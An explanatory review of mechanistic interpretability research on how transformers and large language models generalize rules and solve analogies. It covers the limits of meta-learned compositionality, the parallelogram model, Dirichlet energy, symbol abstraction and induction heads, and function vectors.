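In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, researchers in Darmstadt tested how far MLC training generalizes. They retrained Lake and Baroni's transformer and also trained an LSTM, an older type of network. On 2,000 new queries, the transformer got 95.2% right and the LSTM got 87.8%. They found similar limitations in three of Lake and Baroni's own trained networks.

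Copying practice mattered here, as it did for letter strings. Lake and Baroni included the worked examples as extra training queries. When the Darmstadt group left these out, the transformer's accuracy on new queries fell from 95% to 69%.

The high scores required little generalization. Apart from which words and colours stood for what, 178 of the 200 test episodes used three rules that had also occurred together in training. The group therefore created episodes with unfamiliar rules and demonstrated them in the worked examples as often as familiar ones. The table shows the retrained transformer's accuracy for rules that apply to single words, where F is the function word and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are its arguments.

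| Rule | Repeating the worked examples | New queries |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ F u₂, familiar seven-colour patterns | 100% | 96% |
| u₁ F u₂, seven-colour patterns seen only with other kinds of rule | 100% | 95% |
| F u₁ (function word first) | 91% | 45% |
| F u₁ u₂ (function word first) | 69% | 13% |
| u₁ u₂ F (function word last) | 68% | 15% |
| u₁ F u₂ u₃ (three arguments) | 100% | 34% |
| u₁ F u₂ gives u₁ u₁ (second argument dropped) | 100% | 31% |
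| u₁ F gives u₁ (argument unchanged) | 38% | 6% |
| u₁ F u₂ gives u₁ (only the first argument kept) | 24% | 1% |

The transformer handled new pairings of familiar parts but failed when a rule broke a regularity that all the training rules shared. In training, the function word always followed the first argument, every argument appeared in the output, and every function produced at least two colours when applied to single words. For some of the new rules, the transformer couldn't repeat answers that were in its prompt, so those results are little evidence about whether it can transfer a rule to new words. The results for rules with three arguments or a dropped argument are better evidence, because the transformer repeated the examples of those rules perfectly.

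Accuracy also fell within the range of the training data, from 98.4% on two-word queries to 64.5% on eight-word ones. The accuracy of a transformer trained with 15 worked examples per episode fell from 88% to 41% when the number of examples at test rose from 25 to 40. This resembles the decline that OwnYourAI lists for letter strings, and suggests that a mismatch with the training data could be the cause there too.

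The Darmstadt group also combined two rules that the network could apply separately. Here f reverses the order of its two arguments and g keeps it. In the query "a f b g c f d", the worked examples imply that g applies first, giving "b c". The first f then turns a and "b c" into "b c a", and the last f turns this and d into "d b c a". The retrained transformer answered "a f b g c" correctly every time and "b c a f d" 98.8% of the time, but never got the full query right. It answered "d c b a" 80.5% of the time, as if g also reversed its arguments.

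To solve this query, the network must also infer the order in which to apply the functions. One of Lake and Baroni's networks, trained without the human-like mistakes, also scored 0%, but 90% of its answers were what f and g would give if applied in another order. It may be able to combine the rules and fail only at inferring their order, which would be a narrower problem. Nobody yet knows how well people do on these queries.

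The Darmstadt group concludes that the networks succeed through "recombination, not rule abstraction", inserting new items into structures they practised in training. The group cites similar evidence from *Compositional-ARC* (2025), which extends MLC to visual puzzles. In that study, accuracy on three-step combinations dropped from 87% to 21% when training left out two-step ones.

### Can position remapping explain both results?

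Tang and colleagues traced their circuit in different networks from those that failed the Darmstadt tests, so any link between the circuit and those test results is an inference. The circuit would explain the successes well, because a network that reads an output pattern from the worked example one colour at a time should handle new patterns as well as familiar ones, and should also handle long patterns. The retrained transformer's accuracy did stay between 94% and 99% for rules with outputs of two to eight colours, although the longer outputs were rare in training.

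Position remapping could also explain why putting the function word S first reduced the accuracy of Tang and colleagues' network to chance. The circuit seems to find an argument's position by comparing it with the function word's, and in training the symbol just after S was always third. Suppose the prompt contains the example "S B D = pink blue pink" and the query is "S A B". B comes just after S in the example, so the network would label it 3. It would then use the third symbol in the query, which is B, and fetch blue where it should fetch red.

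A third argument causes a similar problem if the training data never included a label for it. This limit probably comes from the data rather than the procedure, since Tang and colleagues' second network learned to handle functions with up to five arguments.

An earlier finding from the Darmstadt group is also consistent with position remapping. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) describes an episode in which one of Lake and Baroni's networks got only 41% of answers right, largely because it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The only worked example of "twice" applied it to the output of "thrice", giving six colours. The meaning can be worked out from this example, since six is twice three, but position remapping couldn't have used it because it needs an example in which the function applies directly to symbols.

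The failures on one-colour outputs need a different explanation. When a rule returned its single argument unchanged, the transformers gave that colour twice on at least 95% of the simplest queries, whereas a network that only read off positions would have given it once. They must have learned something else about how long an answer should be. Position remapping should also work on rules that drop an argument, but on the one that gives u₁ u₁ the retrained transformer reached only 31%. The network trained without human-like mistakes reached 66%, so part of that failure may come from the mistakes in the training data.

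Position remapping accounts for only some of the results on combined functions. The circuit takes every colour from the prompt and applies one function, so it has no obvious way to store an intermediate result such as "b c a". If the prompt contained an example of the same form, the circuit could still solve a query with two functions by treating the whole phrase as one pattern with more positions. The retrained transformer answered at least 89.9% of such queries correctly. When the examples showed f and g only in the opposite order, its accuracy ranged from 5.1% to 86.7%, depending on which function applied first. But it also solved "a f b f c f d" perfectly without any example of that form, so it must have another way to handle repeated reversals, perhaps one it learned in training.

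Patching could show which of these methods the retrained transformer uses on "a f b g c f d". If it treats the phrase as one pattern, its wrong answer "d c b a" should depend on position labels that run backwards through the whole query. If it works in stages, some activation should represent the intermediate result "b c a", and replacing that activation should change the final answer accordingly.

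## How does a transformer map one set of learned facts onto another?

Position remapping needs a worked example in the prompt. To name the atom's counterpart of the sun without one, a network has to rely on facts it learned in training. A classic proposal for how vectors could support such an analogy is the parallelogram model, which Rumelhart and Abrahamson put forward in 1973. It treats each concept as a point in space and the relation between two concepts as the step from one point to the other. To solve A:B::C:?, take the step from A to B and start it from C:

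$$D \approx C + (B - A)$$

In the analogy king:queen::man:?, adding the vector from king to queen to the vector for man should give the vector for woman. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) notes that if this holds exactly, the four points form a parallelogram.

### Problems with the parallelogram

The model became popular again in the 2010s, when word embeddings trained only on which words occur near each other seemed to follow it. But the standard test was misleading, because the method only works when researchers exclude the three given words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, examined problems such as debug:debugging::scream:?. When those words were allowed, the nearest word to the predicted point was the third word (here "scream") 93% of the time and the second word 5% of the time.

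With those words excluded, the right answer may be the nearest neighbour of the third word. For plurals, Linzen got 70% right by returning that neighbour and ignoring the example pair. Reversing the step between the example words still gave 45%. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) traces the central problem to the steps, which differ too much between word pairs for the arithmetic to work.

Human judgments don't fit the geometry well either. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) reports an experiment in which people rated how similar the relations in two word pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.76 when angry:smile came before exhausted:run, but 2.36 when the order was reversed. The distance between two steps is the same in either order, so it can't reproduce this difference.

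Chen and colleagues also point out that nurse:patient resembles mother:baby, and mother:baby resembles frog:tadpole, but nurse:patient doesn't resemble frog:tadpole. A mother cares for a baby and is also the adult form of one, and a single step has to represent both relations.

Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, in *Parallelograms revisited* (2020), found that the parallelogram model predicted people's most common answers to word analogies relatively well, but rules based on word similarity captured the full range of answers better. This could mean that the parallelogram model is wrong, or that people often give poor answers.

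In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave the same 846 problems to six language models and asked people to rate a large sample of the answers. Five models' answers were rated higher on average than people's, by 0.08 to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The advantage was larger on problems where the models' answers fitted the parallelogram better in GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings. Greater similarity between the answer and the third word didn't predict a larger advantage.

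The models did better mainly because people more often gave weak, unusual answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people and two did worse. A better fit to the parallelogram still predicted which answer had the higher rating, so the parallelogram model seems to describe part of what makes an analogy good.

Liu and colleagues measured the same parallelogram fit in the residual streams of four of the models. It predicted human ratings much less well there than in GloVe, with standardised effects of 0.03 to 0.09 compared with 0.19. The predictions were even weaker when the word vectors came from the full analogy instead of from isolated words. The GloVe parallelogram may therefore describe the models' answers without describing how the models produce them.

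### Two groups with the same relations

Minegishi and colleagues found stronger signs of this arithmetic inside a small transformer they trained on two groups of made-up entities. In their default task, each group has ten entities. Every ordered pair in the first group gets a relation label chosen at random from 10,000, and the matching pair in the second group gets the same label. So if relation 417 leads from entity 1 to entity 2, it also leads from entity 1's counterpart to entity 2's counterpart.

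Formally, if F is the mapping between the groups and r(x, y) is the relation from x to y, then

$$r\big(F(x),F(y)\big)=r(x,y)$$

The network trains on these relational facts and on cross-group facts, which link counterparts through the mapping token f. It also trains on compositional facts, each of which gives an entity, two relations and the entity reached by following both. The training data leaves out a tenth of the compositional facts and a tenth of the cross-group facts for testing. The default task has only ten cross-group facts, so only one cross-group pair is tested. Minegishi and colleagues average their results over three random seeds and also vary the number of entities, so the findings don't depend on one pair alone, but small differences between default runs still mean little.

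The default network has one layer, one attention head and vectors of 128 numbers. Training uses a learning rate of 0.0001 and no weight decay, and the loss counts only the last token of each fact. The main text gives a batch size of 32, but the appendix lists 64. This discrepancy matters for replication because larger batches generally made the network learn the analogies sooner.

### When the analogy appears

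The network first memorizes the training facts, then answers new compositional questions, and only later identifies the missing counterparts. Leaving out more compositional facts delays composition but has little effect on analogy, and leaving out cross-group pairs has little effect on composition. Analogy is also much more sensitive than composition to the data and the training settings.

| Setting | Success on missing cross-group pairs |
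|---|---|
| 100 relation labels | Never appears |
| 1,000 relation labels | Appears, then fades |
| 90% of cross-group pairs left out | Never appears |
| Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 | Appears sooner than with none |
| Weight decay of 1 | Never appears, although composition does |
| Vectors of 64 numbers | Almost never appears |
| Vectors of 128 or 256 numbers | More likely to appear |
| Vectors of 512 numbers | Harder to learn than with 128 or 256 |
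| Many relational facts removed | Fails, although composition survives |

Minegishi and colleagues say the labels matter because the network identifies entities by their relational roles and needs enough different relations to tell those roles apart. How often labels repeat is consistent with this explanation. Each group has 90 relations between ordered pairs. With 10,000 labels, fewer than 1% of these relations share a label with another in the group, so nearly every label identifies a single pair. With 100 labels, more than half do. The correspondence can still be recovered in principle, since two entities are very unlikely to have the same full set of labels. The network may fail because it has to combine many ambiguous clues instead of relying on a few clear ones.

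The network fails when 90% of the pairs are left out. If the relational facts alone were enough to align the two groups, it could use one known pair to get from any entity to its counterpart. The cross-group pairs may therefore help it align the groups as well as learn what f means.

Moderate weight decay helps the transformer learn analogies, as it does in grokking. But strong weight decay stops it from learning analogies while leaving composition intact, so Minegishi and colleagues conclude that smaller weights can't be the full explanation.

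The effect of model size is harder to interpret. At the default learning rate, deeper networks did worse, and a four-layer network showed little alignment between the groups. Deeper networks also did well when Minegishi and colleagues tried other learning rates, so the poor results came at least partly from the training settings. The effect of width might also change with better tuning.

The researchers also relaxed some of the task's artificial features. Performance fell steadily as they mislabelled more of the relations in the second group. The network still learned to make the analogy with four or five groups, using a separate mapping token for each group after the first. It also learned to do so without any mapping token, when it saw three entities from one group and two counterparts and had to supply the third. That version was harder, and accuracy levelled off at a lower value.

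### Finding the counterpart by addition

Minegishi and colleagues propose that the network solves the task in two parts. During training, the embeddings of the two groups take on the same shape. Then, when the network receives an entity and the token f, it adds the two vectors. If e_s is the embedding of the source entity and e_t is the vector for its counterpart, then

$$e_t \approx e_s + f$$

This is the parallelogram model with f, a learned vector, as the step.

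The transformer's parts could carry out the addition as follows. The residual stream at the second position starts as the embedding f. The attention head attends from there to the source entity with weight α and passes on a version of its embedding, multiplied by a matrix M. Leaving aside the feed-forward layer and what the head passes from f to itself, the result is

$$x = f + \alpha M e_s$$

If the head copies the source so that αMe_s is close to e_s, then x is close to e_s + f. The output matrix has a vector u_t for each possible answer t, and the score for t is u_t · x. If these vectors have similar lengths, the answer whose vector is closest in direction to e_s + f gets the highest score.

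For example, suppose three entities in the first group have the embeddings (0,0), (2,0) and (0,1), and f is (1,3). The training data pairs the first with an entity at (1,3) and the second with an entity at (3,3), but leaves out the third pair. Adding f to the third entity gives

$$(0,1)+(1,3)=(1,4)$$

This is the right answer only if the third entity's counterpart is at (1,4). In the first group, the third entity is one unit above the first. If the second group has the same shape, the third counterpart is one unit above (1,3), at (1,4). If training had placed that counterpart at (4,1), addition would work for the two known pairs and fail for the missing one. A network can therefore fit all its training pairs by addition and still not generalize.

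Minegishi and colleagues tracked two quantities to test whether the network uses f in this way. One was the attention from f to the source entity, which tended to rise before the network began to answer correctly. This is weak evidence for addition, because information about the source can reach the position of f only through the attention head. Any method of finding the counterpart, including memorizing the pairs, would need this attention.

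The other quantity, parallelism, is more specific. It is the cosine of the angle between f and the step from the source to the target:

$$\cos(u_t-e_s,\;f)$$

A parallelism of 1 means the vectors point in exactly the same direction. Parallelism rose with performance for both training pairs and missing ones. However, this measure compares the embeddings directly with the output vectors, so it doesn't show whether the head copies the source faithfully or what the feed-forward layer adds.

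Another analysis supports the idea that f changes an entity's group but not its relations. Minegishi and colleagues trained a probe to judge from two entities' embeddings whether a given relation holds between them, which it did with 81.1% accuracy. They then measured how strongly the probe's matrix interacts with the direction f. This measure fell from 0.624 to 0.108 over training, so moving an entity along f came to have little effect on the relations the probe detects.

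### What Dirichlet energy measures

To measure the alignment of the embeddings, Minegishi and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between linked points:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here h_i is the embedding of entity i, and A_ij is 1 if entities i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy fell substantially before the network began to name missing counterparts. When the network with 1,000 relation labels lost the ability again, the energy rose.

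Low energy means that counterparts are close together, which isn't the same as forming parallelograms. In the example above, the squared length of f is 1² + 3² = 10, so the energy is 30 if each of the three pairs counts once. If f were ten times as long and the second group moved to match, the energy would rise to 3,000, but the steps would still be identical and addition would still give the right answers. For n pairs in a perfect parallelogram arrangement, the energy is n‖f‖², which has no upper limit.

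The reverse can also happen. If the three counterparts are at (0.1,0), (2,0.1) and (−0.1,1), the energy is only 0.03, but the steps now point right, up and left, so no single f can produce all three. *ICLR* (2025), a study of how language models rearrange word representations to fit a prompt, notes that the energy is zero if every item has the same representation. A network in that state couldn't tell the entities apart.

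The fall in energy shows that counterparts moved closer together, but only the parallelism measure directly tests for addition. Energy also depends on the length of the vectors. Minegishi and colleagues show that it can rise slightly late in training because the embeddings keep growing, while performance stays the same.

### The same measurements in Gemma and Llama

Minegishi and colleagues then looked for similar signs in pretrained language models, giving them all the facts in the prompt. In one group of entities, relation a led from 1 to 2 and relation b led from 1 to 3. In the other, a led from 6 to 4 and b led from 6 to 7. The prompt paired 1 with 6, and the model had to name the counterpart of 3, which is 7. The numbers are deliberately irregular because, if the groups were 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, a model could get the answer by adding three.

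Gemma 2 2B gave 7 a probability of 0.74. In the later layers of this model and the larger Gemma 2 9B, the energy between counterparts fell while the probability of the right answer, measured with the logit lens, rose. Llama models showed the same pattern. With more entities, the probability of the right answer peaked in later layers. In Gemma 2 9B, energy also fell before probability rose on E-KAR, a set of natural-language analogy questions.

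The good result depended on how Minegishi and colleagues wrote the prompt. When they wrote relations and the mapping in the notation from the small network's task, the probability of 7 dropped to 0.27 and the model preferred 6. When they removed the markers around the entities, the probability of 7 dropped to 0.09. They suspect that some symbols carry associations from pretraining and that the markers help the model keep track of the entities.

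The prompt also allows a simpler solution. Relation b leads to 3 in one group and to 7 in the other, so a model could match the label without using any parallel arrangement. The energy might then fall as a side effect. If entities that aren't counterparts also move closer together in the later layers, the fall in energy has little to do with the analogy, so it would help to check this.

A model can't always use even a clear arrangement of its representations. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models on prompts in which words stood for points on a hidden grid or similar structure. As the prompt grew longer, the words' representations generally came to match the structure, as shown by lower Dirichlet energy. But the models often couldn't use these representations flexibly.

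Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that several of their claims about the mechanism rest mainly on correlations, and call for stronger causal tests such as patching. One such test in the small network would replace the embedding of f with the average step between the known pairs. If the network adds f to the source, its answers should hardly change. The evidence for the addition step is weaker still in Gemma and Llama, where no parallelism result comparable to the small network's supports it.

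### Why the order of training can matter

A mathematical study of a simpler kind of transfer helps explain how shared facts can align two entities. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, consider a network that learns three facts: pikas have feathers, finches have feathers, and pikas are birds. The test is whether it infers that finches are birds. (Real pikas are furry mammals. The study measures whether the network transfers the property, whatever its truth.)

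Their simplified transformer has one attention layer followed by a linear layer. Every entity starts with an embedding at right angles to all the others, so no two are similar at first. The attention layer multiplies each embedding by a learned matrix V. If "pika" and "finch" have to lead to the same answer, "feathers", training can make V map them to nearly the same vector:

$$V e_{\text{pika}} \approx V e_{\text{finch}}$$

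The linear layer then learns to map the vector for "pika" and the relation "is a" to "bird". Its input for "finch" is almost the same, so it also outputs "bird".

Xu and colleagues prove what happens under three training orders, assuming large embeddings, small initial weights and a small learning rate:

- If the network learns all the facts together, and the facts about shared properties occur often enough, it transfers the new property without error.
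- If it first learns that both animals have feathers and then that pikas are birds, it also transfers the property without error.
- If it first learns that finches have feathers and pikas are birds, and only then that pikas have feathers, it fits all three facts but doesn't transfer the property.

In the third case, the two animals share no answers during the first phase, so V maps them to vectors nearly at right angles. With N possible properties, the test error is 1 − 1/N, which is no better than guessing.

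The proof makes the strong assumption that V stays fixed during the second phase, so the late fact about feathers cannot bring the two animals together. Experiments suggest that the effect doesn't depend entirely on this assumption, because Xu and colleagues got almost the same result when they trained all of GPT-2's layers. They also fine-tuned pretrained models on sentences such as "Sofa is used for resting". The table shows how often each model transferred the property.

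| Model | All facts together | Shared property first | Shared property completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2, trained on artificial facts | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

Every model did worst with the last order, but the pretrained models still showed transfer. They may have already learned in pretraining that a chair is furniture, for example, which would help them in any order.

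The evidence that alignment explains the difference is less direct in the largest model. Ordinary similarity between the entities' representations separated the training orders less clearly there, so Xu and colleagues measured similarity using only the strongest 20% of feed-forward activations at certain tokens. That measure matched the success rates, but it required an extra choice about which activations to include.

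They apply the same reasoning to two-step inference, where a network learns that A leads to B and B leads to C, and must infer that A leads to C. In their model, this fails unless the training data also includes facts that lead from B to itself, because without them training doesn't make the vector for A resemble the vector for B. GPT-2 succeeded on 99.7% of tests when its training data included these facts, and on none when it didn't. The network of Minegishi and colleagues could compose relations without such facts, but it was also trained on other two-step examples, which this training data doesn't contain.

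The two studies describe different uses of alignment. If V maps "pika" and "finch" to the same vector, a property of one also applies to the other, but the vector no longer shows which animal it came from. To name a counterpart, a network also has to keep the two entities distinct, and the vector f does this by keeping a consistent step between them. Shared relations may bring counterparts closer together in both cases, but Xu and colleagues' theorems don't cover the mapping task, so they don't show that the order of facts has the same effect there.

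### Adding and subtracting whole networks

Parallelograms can also appear among the weights of entire networks. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (Tenenbaum and McCoy, 2026) used a form of meta-learning called MAML, which searches for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in very few training steps. MLC, by contrast, keeps the weights fixed for each new problem.

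In the simplest experiment, each task was to generate sequences that alternate between two numbers, such as "5 42 5 42". From the same starting weights, Tenenbaum and McCoy trained separate copies of a transformer on the pairs (1, 5), (2, 6) and (2, 5). They then combined the weights:

$$\theta_{(1,5)}+\theta_{(2,6)}-\theta_{(2,5)}$$

Subtracting the last set from the second should leave the change from 5 to 6 in the second place. Adding that change to the first set produced a network for (1, 6), as expected, although no copy had trained on that pair. Over 100 such analogies from each of ten starting points, the combined networks' sequences matched the intended ones with an average score of 1.00, the maximum. On a harder task, where the rules specified whether each number occurred an odd or even number of times, transformers averaged 0.79 even with the most favourable way of describing the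 rules.

Ordinary pretraining on the same data gave weaker results, and random starting weights usually gave the weakest, even after Tenenbaum and McCoy trained those networks until they performed each task perfectly. Combining weights from different MAML starting points gave scores near zero, so a weight change that turns 5 into 6 in one family of networks does not do the same in another.

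## How do large language models carry a pattern or relation over to new items?

Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text and have up to thousands of attention heads, so a procedure for analogies is harder to find in them than in a small network trained only on analogies. An early attempt used Llama-7B-chat because GPT-2 couldn't solve the problems. The prompt gave two examples of reversing three numbers, such as "0 1 2 to 2 1 0", and then left the model to reverse 4 5 6. The logit lens showed the correct next token, 6, appearing about halfway through the model's 32 layers. Ablating that layer's heads one at a time singled out one that attended to the 6 in the prompt. This head probably copied the 6 into the answer, but the experiment didn't show how the model determined which number to copy.

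Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, answer that question for a simpler task. They gave models two complete examples of the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two items of a third. The items were random tokens, so associations between words couldn't help. Leaving out the separators, one prompt reads

"iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe"

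and the next token should be "ks". Llama-3.1 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads each, got 95% of such problems right.

### Three kinds of attention head

According to Yang and colleagues, the model solves the problem in three stages:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads* in early layers turn tokens into roles. At the second "iac", such a head compares the token with the earlier items of the example and attends to the first "iac". What it brings back mainly encodes that item's place in the example, not which token it is. The vector at the second "iac" now contains the role A. In "ilege iac iac", the head would attend to the middle item, and the role would be B.
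2. *Symbolic induction heads* in middle layers predict the next role. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the third item of each complete example and bring back its role, here A.
3. *Retrieval heads* in later layers find the token that fills this role. They attend from the end of the prompt to the item with role A in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives "ks".

Nothing has repeated yet in the unfinished example, so "ks" can only count as an A because it comes first. The role A therefore amounts to "same as the first item", and B to "same as the second". This procedure closely resembles position remapping, which Tang and colleagues found in a small network trained with MLC. Both label an item of the worked example with a position, then fetch the item at that position in the query.

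Yang and colleagues took the idea for the first stage from the abstractor, a modified transformer whose attention retrieves learned symbols instead of information about the tokens. An ordinary transformer has no such component, so if it does the same thing, it must have learned to. The last stage also requires the model to track which token has which role. They assume it does this by adding a vector for the role to the residual stream at the token's position, as earlier work on other tasks suggests.

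### Patching roles and tokens separately

In an ordinary ABA prompt, a head carrying "role A" and a head carrying "ks" both support the same answer. To tell the two kinds of head apart, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts that have the same answer but depend on different roles for it.

| Rule | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ks |

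Suppose we copy a head's output from the ABB run into the ABA run. If the head carries the answer token, nothing should change, because "ks" is right in both. If it carries the role B, the model should favour "ixe", the second item of the unfinished ABA example. A shift to "ixe" can't come from copying a finished answer, because "ixe" is wrong for both prompts. Symbol abstraction heads are patched at the third item of each complete example, and symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt.

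To find retrieval heads, researchers used two prompts with the same rule and swapped the last two tokens in one of them. The swap changes the answer from "ks" to "ixe" while the role stays the same.

They measured how far each patch moved the model towards the predicted answer. If z is a token's score before the softmax in the ordinary run and z* is its score in the patched run, the causal mediation score is

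$$s=\big(z^{*}_{\text{ixe}}-z^{*}_{\text{ks}}\big)-\big(z_{\text{ixe}}-z_{\text{ks}}\big)$$

The patches had effects where the account predicts. Patches that changed the role worked in early layers at the third item of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Patches that changed the token worked in later layers at the end of the prompt. Attention patterns also fit the three stages and were clearer for the second example than for the first.

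The effects of single heads were modest. In Llama-3.1 70B, the strongest symbol abstraction heads scored roughly 0.5 and the strongest symbolic induction heads roughly 1. If the model preferred "ks" by 4 before a patch, a score of 1 means it still prefers "ks" by 3 afterward. The scores show that the heads push the output in the predicted direction, but they don't measure how often swapping the role would make the model give the other rule's answer.

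Ablation showed that the model also depends on these heads. Yang and colleagues removed heads in order of score, starting with the highest, and for each of the three kinds the probability of the right answer fell quickly to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to get the same result.

### How much the roles depend on the tokens

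A fully abstract role would have the same vector whichever token filled it. Yang and colleagues tested this with representational similarity analysis. They compared the similarities between the heads' outputs with those expected if the outputs depended only on roles or only on tokens.

| Output of | Correlation with roles | Correlation with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
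| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The first two kinds of head mainly represent roles, though they keep some information about the tokens. Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell A from B on one set of tokens and tested it on entirely different tokens. The probe was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads, so part of their output represents the role in nearly the same way for any token.

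The patches replaced each head's whole output, so it is less certain that later layers read only the part that the probe uses. A stricter test would swap only that part. The prompt pairs do control for the token at the patched position, since the third item of the first example is "iac" under both rules.

When the model answered wrongly, the outputs of symbol abstraction heads matched the predicted roles almost as well as when it answered correctly (0.47 versus 0.52). The difference was larger for symbolic induction heads (0.49 versus 0.63). So in many failures the model may have identified the roles in the examples but predicted the next role less clearly.

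The number of examples matters too. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traces the same three stages in three model families and finds them well before accuracy becomes high. The causal contribution of individual heads grew by up to eight times as the number of examples rose from one to ten. Patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. A model can therefore have the circuit for a pattern and still answer badly because a single example activates it too weakly.

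Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect when given ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had hardly any symbol abstraction heads. Some of their heads still passed the tests for the two later stages, so passing those tests doesn't show that a model has the whole circuit. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 model has about 2 billion. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) examines how these heads develop in training.

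### From patterns to letters and words

Researchers can use the same patching method on letter strings if they match the prompts carefully. Yang and colleagues paired successor problems such as "ijk → ijl" with predecessor problems such as "jkl → ikl". Both outputs start with i and end with l, but the successor rule changes only the last letter and the predecessor rule changes only the first. For the query wxy, the successor rule gives wxz. If a patch from the predecessor prompt carries the rule, the answer should become vxy.

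Given two examples, Llama-3.1 70B solved 99.2% of the successor problems and 82.0% of the predecessor problems. The three kinds of head again appeared in early, middle and later layers. Retrieval alone can't produce z, because z isn't in the query. Yang and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers had most of their effect after the retrieval heads appeared. They infer that the model first retrieves the corresponding letter, y, and then turns it into z.

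This resembles the last step that Hellwig and colleagues propose for their small network, in which the network applies a change to the matching letter of the query. But the problems given to Llama used the ordinary alphabet, so its feed-forward layers could just store each letter's neighbours. Testing Llama on a permuted alphabet would show whether the same layers can apply a change when the letter order is new.

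Yang and colleagues tested word analogies with pairs such as "lazy : idle" and "energetic : idle", which end in the same word, but the first pair are synonyms and the second are antonyms. Llama-3.1 70B favoured the right answer in 77.0% of synonym problems and 88.4% of antonym problems. This was easier than producing the answer, because the model only had to favour the right word over the one that the other relation would give.

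The three stages appeared again in the same order, but the heads overlapped less. For each pair of rules or relations, the table shows how strongly heads' scores on one correlated with their scores on the other.

| Kind of head | ABA and ABB | Successor and predecessor | Synonym and antonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
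| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Scores for synonyms and antonyms were negatively correlated, so heads that scored high for one tended to score low for the other. This looks more like separate heads for separate relations, since a head that carried whichever relation the examples showed would score high for both. Scores also correlated weakly between tasks. For symbol abstraction heads, the correlation between words and either of the other tasks was only 0.08. The word analogies and the patterns therefore share mostly the order of the stages.

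"Role" also means something different here. In an ABA problem, the role identifies an item already in the prompt. The answer to "rich : poor, fearful : brave, energetic :" is not in the prompt, so the middle layers have to pass on the relation itself, "opposite".

### Function vectors

Researchers had already found vectors that seem to encode such relations. In 2024, Todd and others introduced function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, use a version of the method that works as follows for antonyms:

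1. Run the model on many clean prompts, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on corrupted prompts in which the examples no longer show the relation, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →".
3. In the corrupted run, replace one head's output with its clean average and measure how much more probable the right answer, "dirty", becomes.
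4. Repeat this for every head and task, and pick the few heads with the largest average effect.
5. Add up the outputs of those heads for the task in question. The sum is the function vector.

If x̃ is the corrupted prompt, y the right answer and h̄ the average output of head h on clean prompts, the effect in step 3 is

$$\text{CIE}(h)=p\big(y\mid\tilde{x},\;h\leftarrow\bar{h}\big)-p\big(y\mid\tilde{x}\big)$$

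and the function vector for a chosen set of heads H is

$$v=\sum_{h\in H}\bar{h}$$

Step 1 averages over prompts with different words, which mostly removes what is particular to any one prompt. What remains should be everything the prompts share, including the relation but also features such as their language and layout.

Yang and colleagues calculated the same kind of effect on the ABA and ABB task. Across all heads, it had a correlation of 0.86 with the score for symbolic induction heads but only 0.11 with a measure of ordinary induction heads. The heads with large effects are therefore largely the symbolic induction heads, and the function vector on these patterns seems to consist mostly of the predicted role. When the researchers measured the effect at the third item of each example instead of at the end of the prompt, it had a correlation of 0.47 with the score for symbol abstraction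 heads. They suggest that symbol abstraction heads build the vector within each example and that symbolic induction heads combine the results.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* provides causal support for this. Adding scaled function vectors to prompts without examples raised accuracy to as much as 86%, so the vectors largely replaced the induction stage.

### The same relation in another format

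If a function vector encoded only a relation, it would be the same however the prompt presented that relation. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense, and plural. Each appeared in open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models on 1,050 prompts.

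The function vectors depended heavily on the prompt format. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. Within a type of format, the vectors' average cosine similarity was 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. The separation remained when the multiple-choice answer was a word instead of a letter. Three heads in that model were among the ten most important in every format, but even their outputs for the same relation were nearly at right angles between the two types of prompt.

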